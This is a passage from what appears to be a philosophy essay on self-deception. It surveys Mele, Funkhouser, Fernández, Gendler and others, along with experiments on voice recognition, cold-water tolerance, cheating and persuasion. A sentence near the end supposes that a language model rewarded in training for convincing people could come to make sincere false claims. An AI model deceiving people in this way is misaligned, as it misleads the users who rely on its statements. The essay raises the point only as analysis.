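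Bermúdez responds that intentions can also come from how someone sees, or "frames", his situation. A husband might see believing in his wife as an act of trust and loyalty, and as part of being the man he wants to be. He could then form an intention to believe in her without deliberating.

This plausibly describes some husbands, but it gives little support to Bermúdez's case. Mele had already pointed out that if a difference between two situations explains why an intention arises in only one of them, the same difference might explain the bias directly. A husband who thinks that loyalty means believing in his wife will feel disloyal whenever he dwells on the evidence, and this feeling could turn his attention elsewhere without any intention. To show that intentions are needed, Bermúdez would have to find cases in which the framing could not cause the bias without an intention.

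He may also be asking for too much. Some heavy smokers get lung cancer and others don't, and doctors often can't say why, but this is no reason to doubt that smoking causes it. Some deflationists reply similarly that too many factors affect belief for a theory to predict every case. Others have tried to add to the list of factors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they think emotion is more likely to lead someone into self-deception when the evidence is ambiguous and she doubts she could cope with the truth. Androvna's evidence may not be very ambiguous, but she knows better than most people how little she might be able to do.

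### Whether the self-deceiver is a passive victim

If desires trigger biases that people don't notice, self-deception seems like something that happens to them, like a headache. Critics object that this makes self-deceivers victims of their own motives, when we usually think they have done something and may deserve some blame for it.

The philosopher Kevin Lynch replies that people deceive themselves through their own intentional actions, even though they don't intend the result. He calls this view agentism. Androvna may look for an innocent explanation for her weight loss, and then search worrying blood test results for errors. She does both on purpose because she wants to be well, and she thinks she is finding out whether she is well. She causes her own false belief without intending to, much as a driver who keeps glancing at her phone causes a crash.

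We blame the driver because she knows that phones are dangerous. Levy doubts that self-deceivers usually have this kind of knowledge, since they seldom know that they are biased or which of their beliefs are affected. Mele thinks that people can often recognise and resist the influence of their desires, at least on questions that matter to them. Androvna surely could, because doctors know that they shouldn't diagnose themselves. She is a poor example of a passive victim, but it doesn't follow that she is a deceiver in the full sense that a liar is.

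### Believing what one fears

Some self-deceived people believe things they wish were false. A jealous husband may become convinced on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, although he wants her to be faithful. Mele calls such cases "twisted" and the more familiar kind "straight". Twisted cases are awkward for any theory on which self-deceived people believe what they want to be true, and also for Bermúdez, who would have to explain why a man would intend to acquire a belief he dreads.

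In Pedrini's special issue, Mele explains the husband's suspicion by the error he most wants to avoid, which is trusting a wife who is betraying him, because he would then do nothing to save the marriage. Mele cites psychological research according to which jealousy helps maintain close relationships and is a response to the threat of separation. If *p* is now "she is faithful", with *a* at 9 and *b* at 1, the threshold is 0.9, so the husband can't accept *p* even if its probability is 0.8.

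But a man who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that his wife is having an affair might check her phone without believing that she is, just as people leave a building when they expect the alarm to be false. As with Josh, the consequences of being wrong have to change what the husband believes by changing how he investigates. For example, he might go through her receipts and give more weight to one dinner for two than to a hundred evenings she spent at home.

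Other philosophers look for a hidden benefit. Pears suggests the husband's suspicion keeps him vigilant, which helps him drive away rivals. Barnes would say it reduces some anxiety. Her account works well for a man who worries about fire and becomes convinced he has left the stove on, because he goes back, checks, and stops worrying. It works less well for the husband, because his conviction is likely to make him more anxious.

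Dana Nelkin thinks that every self-deceiver wants to *believe* something, whether or not he wants it to be true. The man with the stove wants to believe it is on, because he will then make sure it is off. On this account, a single motive covers both straight and twisted cases. Mele thinks the account is too restrictive, since someone might end up with an unwelcome belief simply through wanting not to be wrong about the welcome one. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti objects that wanting to believe something regardless of the facts is close to incoherent.

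Mele's explanation fits the husband best, but partly because we can wait until we know what he believes before deciding which mistake he minds more. If he had trusted his wife, we could have said that he would hate to accuse her unjustly. The theory explains his belief only if we have independent evidence of which mistake he minds more, such as how he behaved in earlier relationships or what he said before he became suspicious.

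### One believer is enough

If Mele is right, an ordinary self-deceiver needs no partition in her mind. Androvna is a single believer who thinks that she is well and suspects that she may not be. Biases mislead her, so no part of her has to know the truth and keep it from the rest, and there is no inner deceiver whose state of mind would need explaining. Philosophers who think that she knows perfectly well that she is dying will say that a suspicion isn't enough to account for her behaviour.

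She can be wrong about why she believes what she does, even as a single believer. If a colleague asks why she is so sure she is well, she will answer that she assessed her symptoms as she would a patient's. Her answer is sincere, but it leaves out her fear. Without that fear, she would have booked the scan.

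## Self-deception as error about one's own beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a common objection to Mele's account with the case of Ellen, who says she is doing well in her biology class but never looks at her test results. She claims she doesn't need to, because she knows she didn't miss anything. She rushes off when her teacher tries to speak to her after class, and she ignores an email with the subject line "your class performance". The thought of reading it gives her a flash of dread. According to the objection, a biased belief that she is doing well doesn't, on its own, explain why she avoids her teacher.

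Several philosophers answer that she believes she is failing, not that she is doing well, and that she is mistaken about her own state of mind.

### Doubt and deep conflict

Mele would say that Ellen believes she is doing well but suspects that she isn't. He also denies that self-deception requires inner conflict. In Pedrini's special issue, he counts some bigots as self-deceived although they feel none.

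Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, thinks that conflict is typical of self-deceivers and that a small change to Mele's theory explains it. The change is to ask how confident Ellen is that she is doing well in class, rather than whether she believes it. Good evidence affects normal people, so her wish to do well may raise her confidence without removing her doubts. If the evidence justifies 10 per cent confidence and she has 50, Lynch would say she is deceiving herself, even though she doesn't believe outright that she is doing well. Because her grade matters to her, her doubts nag at her in a way they wouldn't nag at a classmate who was equally unsure how Ellen was doing.

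Porcher (2012) argues in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception* that varying confidence can't explain the hardest cases. To count as believing she is well, Androvna must be more than 50 per cent confident of it, but her farewell letters suggest that she is sometimes more confident that she is dying. If we let her confidence move anywhere between 0 and 1 to suit whatever she is doing, Porcher says, we can no longer use her beliefs to explain or predict anything.

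This complaint is unfair because the changes aren't arbitrary. Chan and Rowbottom (2019), whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, describe what causes them. A husband's confidence in his wife drops when he finds threatening evidence. The shock reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful, so he dwells on signs of her love and becomes confident again. We could use this account to predict that he will be most suspicious just after finding a strange phone number, and more trusting a few days later.

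Doubt alone may not explain other cases, which the philosopher Eric Funkhouser calls deeply conflicted. In one of his examples, Nicole tells her friends, and herself, that her husband isn't having an affair with a certain woman. But she goes out of her way to avoid the places where she would find them together if he were. Her behaviour suggests that she knows about the affair, but it doesn't prove it, since people also put off opening a letter from the hospital when they don't know what it says.

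### Believing that one believes

Funkhouser's original explanation, which Jordi Fernández shares, is that Nicole believes her husband is having an affair but believes that she believes he isn't. The first belief is about her husband and the second, a second-order belief, is about her own beliefs, so they don't contradict each other and the static paradox doesn't arise. Her belief about the affair explains why she avoids certain restaurants, while her second-order belief explains why she can defend her husband without feeling that she is lying.

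Funkhouser also treats avoidance as evidence of what self-deceivers want. If Ellen mainly wanted to do well in biology, she would look at her tests to find out what to revise. Refusing to look makes more sense if she mainly wants to *believe* that she is doing well. According to Baghramian and Nicholson, Funkhouser thinks Ellen gets only the experience of having this belief, not the belief itself.

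Fernández (2013), in *Self-deception and self-knowledge*, explains where Ellen goes wrong. On his view, people normally conclude that they have a belief from the same grounds on which they hold it. Dark clouds, for example, lead you both to believe that it will rain and to think that you believe this. Ellen's grounds, which include her teacher's worried face and the questions she couldn't answer, support believing that she is failing, so she ought to think that she believes this. Instead she thinks she has a belief for which she has hardly any grounds. Fernández says she violates an epistemic obligation, a duty about how to form beliefs, so on his account she is at fault and not just badly informed about herself.

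Some philosophers would deny that Ellen could make this mistake. Parrott (2017), in *Self blindness and self knowledge*, quotes Sydney Shoemaker's suggestion that the belief that one believes something has the original belief "as an essential part". If Shoemaker is right, Ellen can't believe that she believes she is doing well unless she does believe it. She would then hold both beliefs, and the static paradox would return. But people do seem able to make such mistakes. A man brought up in a church may assume that he believes in an afterlife, then realise at his brother's funeral that he hasn't believed in one for years.

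### Avowal and pretence

Audi proposes, more simply, that self-deceivers unconsciously believe the truth and sincerely avow the opposite without believing it. Porcher, in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, quotes Audi's example of a dying patient with better-than-average medical knowledge, who talks of recovery and discusses her plans for the distant future. She sounds either not quite convinced or too convinced, and she is often depressed or anxious afterwards.

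It isn't clear what makes her talk sincere if she doesn't believe it. A patient putting on a brave face for her children could say the same things and feel just as low afterwards. Funkhouser and Fernández can tell the two apart, because only the self-deceiver thinks she believes what she is saying. Audi probably needs something similar.

Tamar Gendler (2007) explains self-deception as pretence rather than false belief. On her view, Ellen imagines a world in which she is doing well, and the imagined world can become vivid enough to guide much of what she does. She keeps imagining it because she likes it, whatever the evidence. In an example of Gendler's that Lynch discusses, a man denies that he is terminally ill and explains why the diagnosis must be wrong. He is then offered a drug that would cure him if he were ill but harm anyone who didn't have the illness. He takes it, and Gendler concludes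 that he really believed he was ill.

Lynch explains why taking the drug seems to be better evidence of what the man believes than his words are. If he is ill, he risks nothing by telling visitors that he is well, but he would die if he refused the drug. In general, people show what they believe by what they are willing to risk, so tasting a dish is better evidence that you think it is safe than saying so.

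But the man's choice shows less than Gendler and Lynch suggest. Suppose dying would be ten times as bad for him as the harm the drug does to a healthy person. He should then take the drug if he thinks the chance that he is ill is greater than one in eleven, so he could take it while 80 per cent confident that he is well. For his choice to be good evidence that he believes he is ill, the drug would have to harm a healthy person about as much as the untreated illness harms a sick one.

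The pretence account also has difficulty explaining people who take large risks on their false beliefs, like the businesswoman who takes out a loan because she expects profits. Gendler could say that a pretence is guiding her, but Baghramian and Nicholson point out that a pretence which feels and works like a belief is hard to tell apart from one. Gendler replies that beliefs, unlike pretences, have to respond to the evidence. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* objects that her argument confuses the state of believing something with the process of forming the belief. This objection seems right, because people may aim at the truth when they form a belief but often keep it for years after the evidence for it has gone.

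### No definite answer

Perhaps there is no fact about whether Ellen believes she is doing well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions, including tendencies to say, do and feel certain things. Ellen says she is doing well and seems confident, as a student who believed it would, but she can't bring herself to open an email from her teacher. Schwitzgebel says that someone like this is in an in-between state of belief. Similarly, if a man is at ease with his colleagues but dreads parties, we could know everything about how he behaves and still not be able to answer yes or no when asked whether he is shy.

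Porcher recommends that we stop worrying about what self-deceivers really believe and instead describe in detail how they are disposed to act and feel. Funkhouser moved towards this view in 2009. In *Practical Self-Deception* (2012), he adds that self-deceivers often only half succeed, and not just with beliefs. He describes a boy who loves drawing but whose father teaches him that the arts are impractical and unmanly. The boy tries hard to value business instead and now calls art a waste of time, though he still catches himself doodling. If he said he didn't care about art, that would be about half true.

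Lynch objects that such views treat words and risky actions as equally good evidence of belief. He is right that what a person is willing to risk can settle what they believe in some cases, but Ellen's may not be one of them. She turns down her teacher's help, which would be foolish if she knew she was failing, but she also avoids looking at her marks, which would be odd if she were sure she was passing.

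### Knowing about one's own bias

Richard Holton (2001) also thinks self-deceivers must be wrong about themselves, but his argument concerns how they formed their beliefs. Suppose a father has read his son's dull novel and thinks it is a masterpiece. He admits that he skips the reviews because he would rather keep his opinion. His opinion is false and biased by love for his son, so he could meet the four conditions Mele proposed in 1997. Holton would say that he is wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived, because he has made no mistake about himself.

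Mele's sixth condition deals with this case, because the father doesn't think his reasoning is properly directed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fernández objects that this condition leaves out people who never reflect on their reasons. This isn't a serious problem, because Mele claims to give only sufficient conditions. Fernández and Funkhouser's better objection is that the condition doesn't cover errors about what one believes.

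However, Holton's argument doesn't require self-deceivers to make that kind of error. They could be wrong only about why they hold a belief, as Androvna is on Mele's account.

### Whether someone who knows the truth is deceived

Lynch thinks that if Nicole really knows about the affair, she is an escapist, not a self-deceiver. Escapists avoid thinking about something they know, for example by drinking or by seeing only people who won't remind them of it. Lynch takes the distinction from a 1990 article by Longeway.

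Lynch argues that the term "self-deception" would be ambiguous if it covered escapism too. If we heard that Jones was deceiving himself about his debts, we would have to ask whether he didn't believe he had any, or whether he knew about them and wouldn't face them. Escapism also has little in common with deceiving another person, since the escapist knows the truth and a deceived person doesn't.

This objection is strong against Audi and Gendler, whose self-deceivers believe the truth and only avow or pretend otherwise. It is weaker against second-order accounts, on which Nicole does end up with a false belief, but about herself. These accounts don't fit well with how people talk, though. If Nicole later says "I was fooling myself about him", she seems to mean that she was wrong about her husband, not about her own mind.

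### Stating a belief and attributing one

*Fernández On Transparency* (2020) quotes the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation that you work out whether you believe something by using whatever procedure you have for working out whether it is true. If someone asks whether you think the chemist's is open, you think about its opening hours, not about yourself. This helps to explain why people usually trust avowals. Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias* ("Self-knowledge of beliefs"), lists Richard Moran and Fernández among the philosophers who have built theories on this idea.

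Moran contrasts stating a belief in this way with attributing one to yourself from evidence, as another person might. For example, a woman in therapy may accept from how she behaves that she believes her brother betrayed her. She can report this belief but can't avow it, because when she thinks about what her brother actually did, she finds no betrayal in it.

When people consider the world to say what they believe, they make up their minds or confirm what they already think, and they usually act accordingly. Ellen leaves out the most important evidence when she considers the question. She may briefly conclude that she is doing well, but this conclusion doesn't guide her when the email arrives. A friend who has watched her dodge the teacher all term may know better than she does what she believes.

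Ellen could also reason as her friend does and say, "I must think I'm failing, or I'd have opened that email." That answer might well be more accurate than her usual one. But she would be treating her belief as a fact she had discovered about herself, and she still wouldn't have looked at her marks and made up her mind.

### Sincerity and accuracy

A self-report can be sincere without being accurate, that is, without matching how the speaker really is. Suppose Ellen says "I think I'm doing well in biology", and suppose that Funkhouser and Fernández are right that people can be wrong about their own beliefs. Her report could then be any of the following:

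| Case | What Ellen believes | What she thinks she believes | Sincere? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and sincere | She is doing well | She is doing well | Yes | Yes |
| Lie | She is failing | She is failing | No | No |
| Self-deception | She is failing | She is doing well, because she wants to believe it | Yes | No |
| Ignorant error | She is failing | She is doing well, because she hasn't noticed that she has changed her mind | Yes | No |

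In the case of ignorant error, Ellen is like someone who still calls a band her favourite years after she stopped listening to it. Confabulation, in which people unknowingly make up a false account of themselves, can also produce sincere but inaccurate reports.

A check for lying compares what people say with what they take to be true. However good the check is, it will miss self-deception, because self-deceived people don't take their own statements to be false.

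Mele locates the error elsewhere. On his account, Ellen does believe she is doing well, so her report of that belief is accurate. But the belief is false, and so is her explanation that she holds it because she knows the material. She takes both to be true, so she still passes the check.

A liar can also tell the truth by mistake. Suppose Ellen is deceiving herself, and says "I think I'm failing" to comfort a friend who is struggling. She takes this to be false, so she is lying, but it is an accurate report of what she believes. (It isn't a grounded report, one caused by the belief it describes, since she would have said it anyway.)

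Comparing Ellen's words with her behaviour is a better way to find inaccurate reports. If she says she thinks she is doing well but signs up for a remedial class, we have some reason to doubt her. But we still wouldn't know whether she was lying, was deceiving herself, or hadn't noticed that she had changed her mind.

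## Experiments on self-deception in people

Psychologists who study self-deception also compare people's words with something else they do, such as sweat, bet money or keep an arm in cold water. The theories predict different results. If self-deceivers have divided minds, we should find signs of the true belief alongside the false one. If they are only biased, they should act on the false belief even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. If they are wrong about their own minds, they should act on the truth while sincerely saying something else.

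### Recorded voices

The psychologist Harold Sackeim tried to demonstrate self-deception in the laboratory. *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon* (Gur and Sackeim, 1979) set four conditions for it. A person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

Gur and Sackeim played fragments of recorded speech to 60 undergraduates and asked them who was speaking. People tend to dislike the sound of their own recorded voice, so they have a motive for not recognising it. Students sometimes said that a recording of themselves was someone else, while their skin response, a measure of sweating, suggested that they had recognised it. Gur and Sackeim took the answer as evidence that the student believed the voice was someone else's, and the skin response as evidence that the student also believed it was their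 own.

In a second experiment, Gur and Sackeim first gave another 60 undergraduates an experience of success or failure. Students who had failed were more likely to miss their own voices, and those who had succeeded were more likely to mistake other people's voices for their own. Gur and Sackeim concluded that the mistakes were motivated.

Mele doubts that the skin response shows a belief. A body may react to a familiar sound on less evidence than a person needs to form a belief about it, even an unconscious one. Similarly, a hiker may flinch at a coiled rope without believing that it is a snake. Mele also points out that two other psychologists, Douglas and Gibbins, found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. The students' skin responses may have shown only that the voice was familiar, which doesn't contradict "that isn't me". *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985), a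 reply to Sackeim and Gur, argues that the data didn't require self-deception.

The second experiment has a simpler explanation too. Failure may make people more reluctant to say "that's me", and success may make them readier to say it. Students who had failed would then miss their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded would claim more voices that weren't theirs. As on Mele's account, their motives would be biasing how much evidence they required. The voice studies are therefore compatible with a partition but don't favour it. They also fit the view that people can be wrong about what they believe, if we count the skin response as a belief.

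A patient with brain damage provides better evidence that someone can register a fact while denying it. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a man who seemed unaware of things on his left after a stroke. When asked whether a target was present, he was slow to say no if there wasn't one, presumably because he was still looking. But when there was a target on his left, he said no about as fast as he detected targets on his right.

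People have more control over how long they search than over how much they sweat, so the man's speed is harder to dismiss as a reflex. His case supports the first three of Gur and Sackeim's conditions better than their own experiments do. It doesn't support the fourth, because nothing suggests that he wanted the target to be absent.

### Cold water and a healthy heart

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students, falsely, that there were two types of heart, one of which meant a shorter life, and that exercise would reveal a person's type by changing their tolerance of cold. Some students heard that exercise raised tolerance in people with healthy hearts, and others heard that exercise lowered it. The students then rode an exercise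 bike for a minute and put their arms back in the water.

Most students' tolerance of cold water changed in the direction that meant good news about their hearts, although keeping an arm in cold water does not make the heart healthier. Yet most of the students denied having tried to change their result.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these students believed they hadn't tried, but also unconsciously believed that they had. Mele accepts that they tried and that their denials were sincere, but he sees no need to assume the unconscious belief. He argues that a student's wish for a healthy heart, and his belief that lasting longer would be a sign of one, are enough to explain why he kept his arm in the water.

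Mele compares the students to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. She can act on that wish for love without believing, even unconsciously, that she is doing so. Mele also accepts Quattrone and Tversky's suggestion that the denials came so easily because most people think they can't control how much pain they can bear, so they wouldn't suspect themselves of doing it.

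Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that Mele's account requires a motive to do a great deal, because whatever shifted a student's tolerance had to register both his natural limit and the faked one, and so had to manufacture evidence as well as misread it. But a cruder process might have been enough. The cold is easier to put up with if every extra second is a sign of a long life, and a student will be keen to get his arm out if every second is a sign of an early death. He can stop when he has had enough on both occasions, and no process in him has to compare the two times.

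If that is what happened, some of the denials may have been true, because the story would have changed how bearable the water was without the student trying to do anything. Other students may have been too embarrassed to tell the experimenters they had cheated. But if the denials were sincere and false, the experiment favours explaining self-deception as error about oneself. These students were wrong about what they were doing and why, which doesn't require them to have had two beliefs about it.

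The second worry also applies to three experiments by von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin. People who rated a task they had done well at as more important than one they had failed at were also the ones who cheated on maths problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. This could be a sign of self-deception, as the researchers concluded, but people who cheat knowingly also like to have an excuse in case they are questioned.

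### Making a guess look right

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec propose a model of what the students in the cold-water experiment were doing. They divide a person into an actor, which chooses what to do, and an interpreter, which infers from these choices what the person is like. The actor chooses with the aim of getting a flattering verdict from the interpreter, which tries to be accurate. This is close to partitioning the mind, and they admit that the same equations would describe one person deceiving another.

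They also separate three levels of belief. Deep belief guides what a person does, and she mostly can't inspect it. Stated belief is what she says, and experienced belief determines how she feels afterwards. She attempts self-deception when she states something that differs from her deep belief, and succeeds if her experienced belief comes to match what she stated.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec report that one of them saw a doctoral student announce over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year, though she had almost nothing to show for about six years' work. When a friend said she would never finish it, she threw her drink in his face. She may have convinced herself, or she may have known that she was unlikely to finish, in which case her self-deception had failed. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that Mele's account doesn't allow for failed self-deception, because a bias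 that leaves a belief unchanged is no bias at all. But Mele could borrow Lynch's answer that her hopes made her more confident of finishing without making her believe that she would.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested their model on 85 people, who first classified a series of written signs as male or female. In a second round, participants guessed the sex of each sign before seeing it, then saw it and classified it again. One group could win $40 for accurate classifications, and the other for accurate guesses. Participants who wrongly guessed that a sign was male could make the guess look right by classifying the sign as male, but the guess would still be wrong.

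Suppose someone has guessed "male". Let *q* be how probable she thinks it, at the level of deep belief, that the sign is male. Let *c* be the reward for a correct classification and *g* the reward for a correct guess. Let *d* be how much likelier "male" seems to her after she has said "male" than after she has said "female", and let *w* be the weight she gives to good news of this kind. Their equations imply that she will say "male" if

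*q* > 1/2 − (*w* × *g* × *d*) / (2 × *c*)

If she gives good news no weight, the threshold is 0.5. If *w* is 0.1, *g* is 4, *d* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the threshold falls to 0.4, so she will call a sign male even if she privately thinks it is only 45 per cent likely to be male. If *g* falls to 1, the threshold is 0.475 and she will call the same sign female. The model therefore predicts more self-deception when guesses are worth more.

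People did behave this way. The researchers compared how often someone reversed her first classification to match her guess with how often she reversed it against her guess, which they treated as ordinary inconsistency. The figures were 18.3 per cent to match the guess and 11.7 per cent against it in the group with the bonus for classifications, and 23.4 and 8.6 per cent in the group with the bonus for guesses.

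About 35 people showed no significant bias. The 20 with a moderate bias became more confident after a classification that matched their guess. The 30 with the strongest bias made classifications that matched their guesses 76 per cent of the time. They made these matching classifications quickly, but their confidence didn't rise. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that these people partly knew something was wrong, since nobody can guess three out of four correctly without looking.

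This may be right, but people who cared mainly about their guesses might have stopped looking carefully and repeated whatever answer they had just given. That would explain why the most biased people were so fast, and why their accuracy dropped from 66.2 to 62.8 per cent. It doesn't explain the moderate group, because repeating an answer is no reason to feel surer of it. The moderate group is good evidence of motivated bias but weaker evidence of an inner actor and interpreter, because people's deep beliefs were inferred from their earlier answers, and nothing in the experiment showed directly that they still held them.

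### Tests with an answer key

In 2011 Zoë Chance and three colleagues gave students a ten-question general-knowledge test. Half of them had the answers at the bottom of the page, with instructions to use them only for marking. These students scored higher, so some of them must have cheated. Everyone then looked through a second test that had no answers, predicted their score, and took the test. The students who had been given answers to the first test predicted higher scores than the others but did no better.

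Mind Hacks' *Downsides of being a convincing liar* (2015) describes a further experiment in which students could earn money by predicting their scores accurately. Those who had been able to cheat still overestimated their scores, and earned 20 per cent less than the others. On Lynch's principle that people show what they believe by what they will risk, these students believed their predictions and weren't just boasting. If a student had secretly known the truth, he could have lowered his prediction and collected the money. The results therefore favour bias over a hidden true belief as the explanation.

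Mistaken beliefs about oneself may not require a motive. People often expect their next result to be like their last one, even when they have good reason not to. They also tend to think, once they have seen an answer, that they knew it already. The British Psychological Society describes a study of this second tendency by Matthew Stanley and colleagues, in which 147 people answered 24 questions with the correct answers printed upside down in small type. Half the questions were so hard that none of the 95 people in a pilot test had answered any of them correctly. People who cheated claimed to have known the answers all along. We can't tell from the claim alone whether they were sincere, but if they were, they were wrong about where their answers had come from.

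According to National Geographic's *People don't know when they're lying to themselves*, Chance also found that people know they are sometimes dishonest but don't know that they can deceive themselves about that dishonesty afterwards. This finding supports Levy, who doubts that self-deceivers are usually aware of their own bias.

The effect has been difficult to reproduce. Undorf, Mah and colleagues ran four experiments in *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests* and registered their predictions in advance. Chance and colleagues had published a follow-up in 2015, *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, in which people took four tests in a row.

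| Experiments | People | Did people overestimate their next score after having the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and colleagues (2011), general-knowledge tests | 131, 78 and 136 | Yes, in all three |
| Chance and colleagues (2015), first experiment | 71 | Yes, on the next two tests but not the one after |
| Chance and colleagues (2015), second experiment | 148 | Yes, and again after a second chance to cheat |
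| Undorf and colleagues, online | 90 | No |
| Undorf and colleagues, classrooms, with Chance's questions | 88 | Yes |
| Undorf and colleagues, predictions for each question | 102 | No |
| Undorf and colleagues, both kinds of prediction | 214 | No |

People cheated in all four of the later experiments, so a lack of cheating doesn't explain the different results. When Undorf and colleagues combined their results, the data on predictions of whole scores were about 33 times more likely if cheating didn't cause overconfidence than if it did. In the one later experiment that found the effect, scores without the answers averaged only 23 per cent. The effect may therefore depend on hard questions, although Chance and colleagues found it in 2015 with scores of around 50 per cent. The effect may be real, but it is too unreliable to support much of a theory.

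More recent work has studied what makes self-deception fade. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025), people who had seen the answers kept overestimating their scores through three further tests if they received no feedback or only ambiguous negative feedback. With real negative feedback, they overestimated their scores only on the first of the three. This resembles the claim that emotion leads people into self-deception more easily when the evidence is ambiguous.

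Clear feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence, though. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports surveys of 3,388 tournament chess players with an average of nearly 19 years' experience. On average, they thought they were 89 points better than their official ratings. The usual formula predicts that a player with an 89-point advantage will score about five points in every eight games, so the average player apparently expects to beat someone with the same rating. Some improving players may be right that their ratings lag behind their ability, but this is hard to believe of most people who have played for decades.

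### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

If false beliefs make people lose money and chess games, it is odd that evolution left us so prone to them. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. Liars may give themselves away with shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice. Someone who believes the falsehood he is telling has nothing to be nervous about, so he shows none of these signs.

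William von Hippel and Trivers developed the hypothesis in 2011. They added that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping a lie and the truth apart, and may escape punishment if others discover the falsehood, since they can honestly say they believed it. They also suggested that someone might keep the truth in unconscious memories or attitudes while consciously believing the falsehood, which would be a kind of partition.

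An experiment in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues, March 2026) supports the claim about nervousness. Thirty-two people solved logic problems and then tried to persuade a supposed expert in lie detection that they had done better than most. Before each conversation, a computer told them that they were among the best or among the worst, either certainly or probably. This feedback was random, and they had to claim success regardless of it.

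People who were certain they had done badly sweated more than those who were certain they had done well, and thought they had been less convincing. Those who were unsure fell in between. Romano Cappi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty allows a partial form of deception, with fewer of the drawbacks of lying.

But being "certainly among the worst" is unpleasant news, and people might sweat because of the news rather than the lie. The researchers also combined "probably among the best" and "probably among the worst" into one condition, so it isn't surprising that its average fell in the middle. Since people only said what the researchers had asked them to say, the experiment shows at most that a less certain liar has less to hide. It doesn't show that anyone came to believe the claim, so it fits all three kinds of theory.

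The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested Trivers's hypothesis more directly in 2019, in two experiments with a total of 688 people. Everyone took a difficult test. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, everyone stated privately how well they thought they had done. Both groups were overconfident, but those who knew they would be trying to persuade someone were about 50 per cent more overconfident.

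Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave people feedback that was informative but sometimes wrong. The gap between the groups grew, because those who had nobody to persuade adjusted their opinions more. The errors made some people more confident than others by luck alone, and these people were more persuasive in the conversations that followed. This shows that confidence itself helped them, rather than charm making people both more confident and more convincing.

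The result favours motivated bias. Someone who expects to argue that she did well will probably think of reasons why she did, such as the puzzle she solved in ten seconds. If she forgets to think of reasons on the other side, she will overrate herself. As with Betty and her candidate, this requires no plan and no hidden knowledge of the truth.

### Objections to the evolutionary hypothesis

It isn't obvious that a self-deceiver gains anything if part of her still knows the truth. Mele points out that an unconscious true belief doesn't help anyone deceive others, and might expose the deceiver. On Gur and Sackeim's own interpretation of their experiments, the students' skin responses revealed what they unconsciously believed. Trivers accepted Gur and Sackeim's definition of self-deception, but Mele thinks the hypothesis works better without it, because someone who has only the false belief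 has no true belief that her body could reveal.

Someone who thinks self-deceivers hold both beliefs could answer that the hidden one is useful for other purposes. A man who convinces his rivals, and himself, that he isn't afraid of them might still avoid dark alleys. But the more his hidden belief influences what he does, the more likely his rivals are to notice.

Another difficulty is that people are bad at detecting lies. In laboratory experiments, they do only a little better than chance at judging whether strangers are telling the truth. If ordinary liars usually go undetected, they have little to gain from believing their own lies and a good deal to lose from holding false beliefs. These experiments may be a poor guide, though, because our ancestors mostly lied to people who knew them well, could question them repeatedly and had something at stake.

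The hypothesis also fits some cases much better than others. It fits an overconfident job applicant, who has somebody to persuade, better than it fits Ellen, who has nobody to persuade when she leaves her teacher's email unopened. Androvna had colleagues to reassure, but she could have done so more safely by lying to them while she got treatment. Perhaps a tendency that evolved for dealing with other people also operates when we are alone, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

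Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments don't show what self-deception evolved for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may be a by-product of our evolutionary history. People may overrate themselves because they focus on whatever interests them, and being more convincing may be a side effect rather than the reason this tendency evolved.

### When persuasion pays

Part of Trivers's argument doesn't depend on evolution. It applies wherever people get rewards for being believed:

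1. An audience that can't easily check a claim judges it partly by whether the speaker seems sincere.
2. The audience rewards speakers it believes and punishes those it catches lying.
3. Among people who make a false claim, those who believe it are harder to catch.
4. So people who sincerely make false claims do better than people who lie.
5. If rewards affect who goes on speaking, or what speakers come to believe, sincere false claims become more common relative to lies.

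Suppose a company sells a boiler that cuts heating bills by a tenth, but most of its sales staff tell customers that it cuts them by half. Some know this is false, but others have talked themselves into believing it. Believers sell to half their customers, liars to 30 per cent, and the few who give the true figure to 10 per cent. If the company keeps its best salespeople each year and sacks anyone it catches lying, it will eventually have a sales force of believers, even if nobody deceives himself on purpose and the manager doesn't want anyone to.

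Stricter punishment for lying would make this worse, since it would remove the liars but not the believers. It might also encourage the remaining liars to stop looking at the figures. The same argument would apply to a language model if training rewarded it for convincing people, provided it can have beliefs at all.

The fifth step is the weak point, because false beliefs harm the people who hold them. A salesman who believes the claim may buy the boiler for his own house and learn from his bills that the claim is false. The company can't count on this, since most of its staff will never own one. It would do better to base sales staff's pay on how customers' bills compare with what they were promised, so that a salesman who makes a false promise loses as much money whether or not he believes it.

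## Confabulation and the unity of an agent

Ellen avoids her teacher while saying that all is well, and the boiler salesman sincerely gives customers a false figure. Neither is fully unified, but they fall short in different ways, because unity comes in at least three kinds.

### Three kinds of unity

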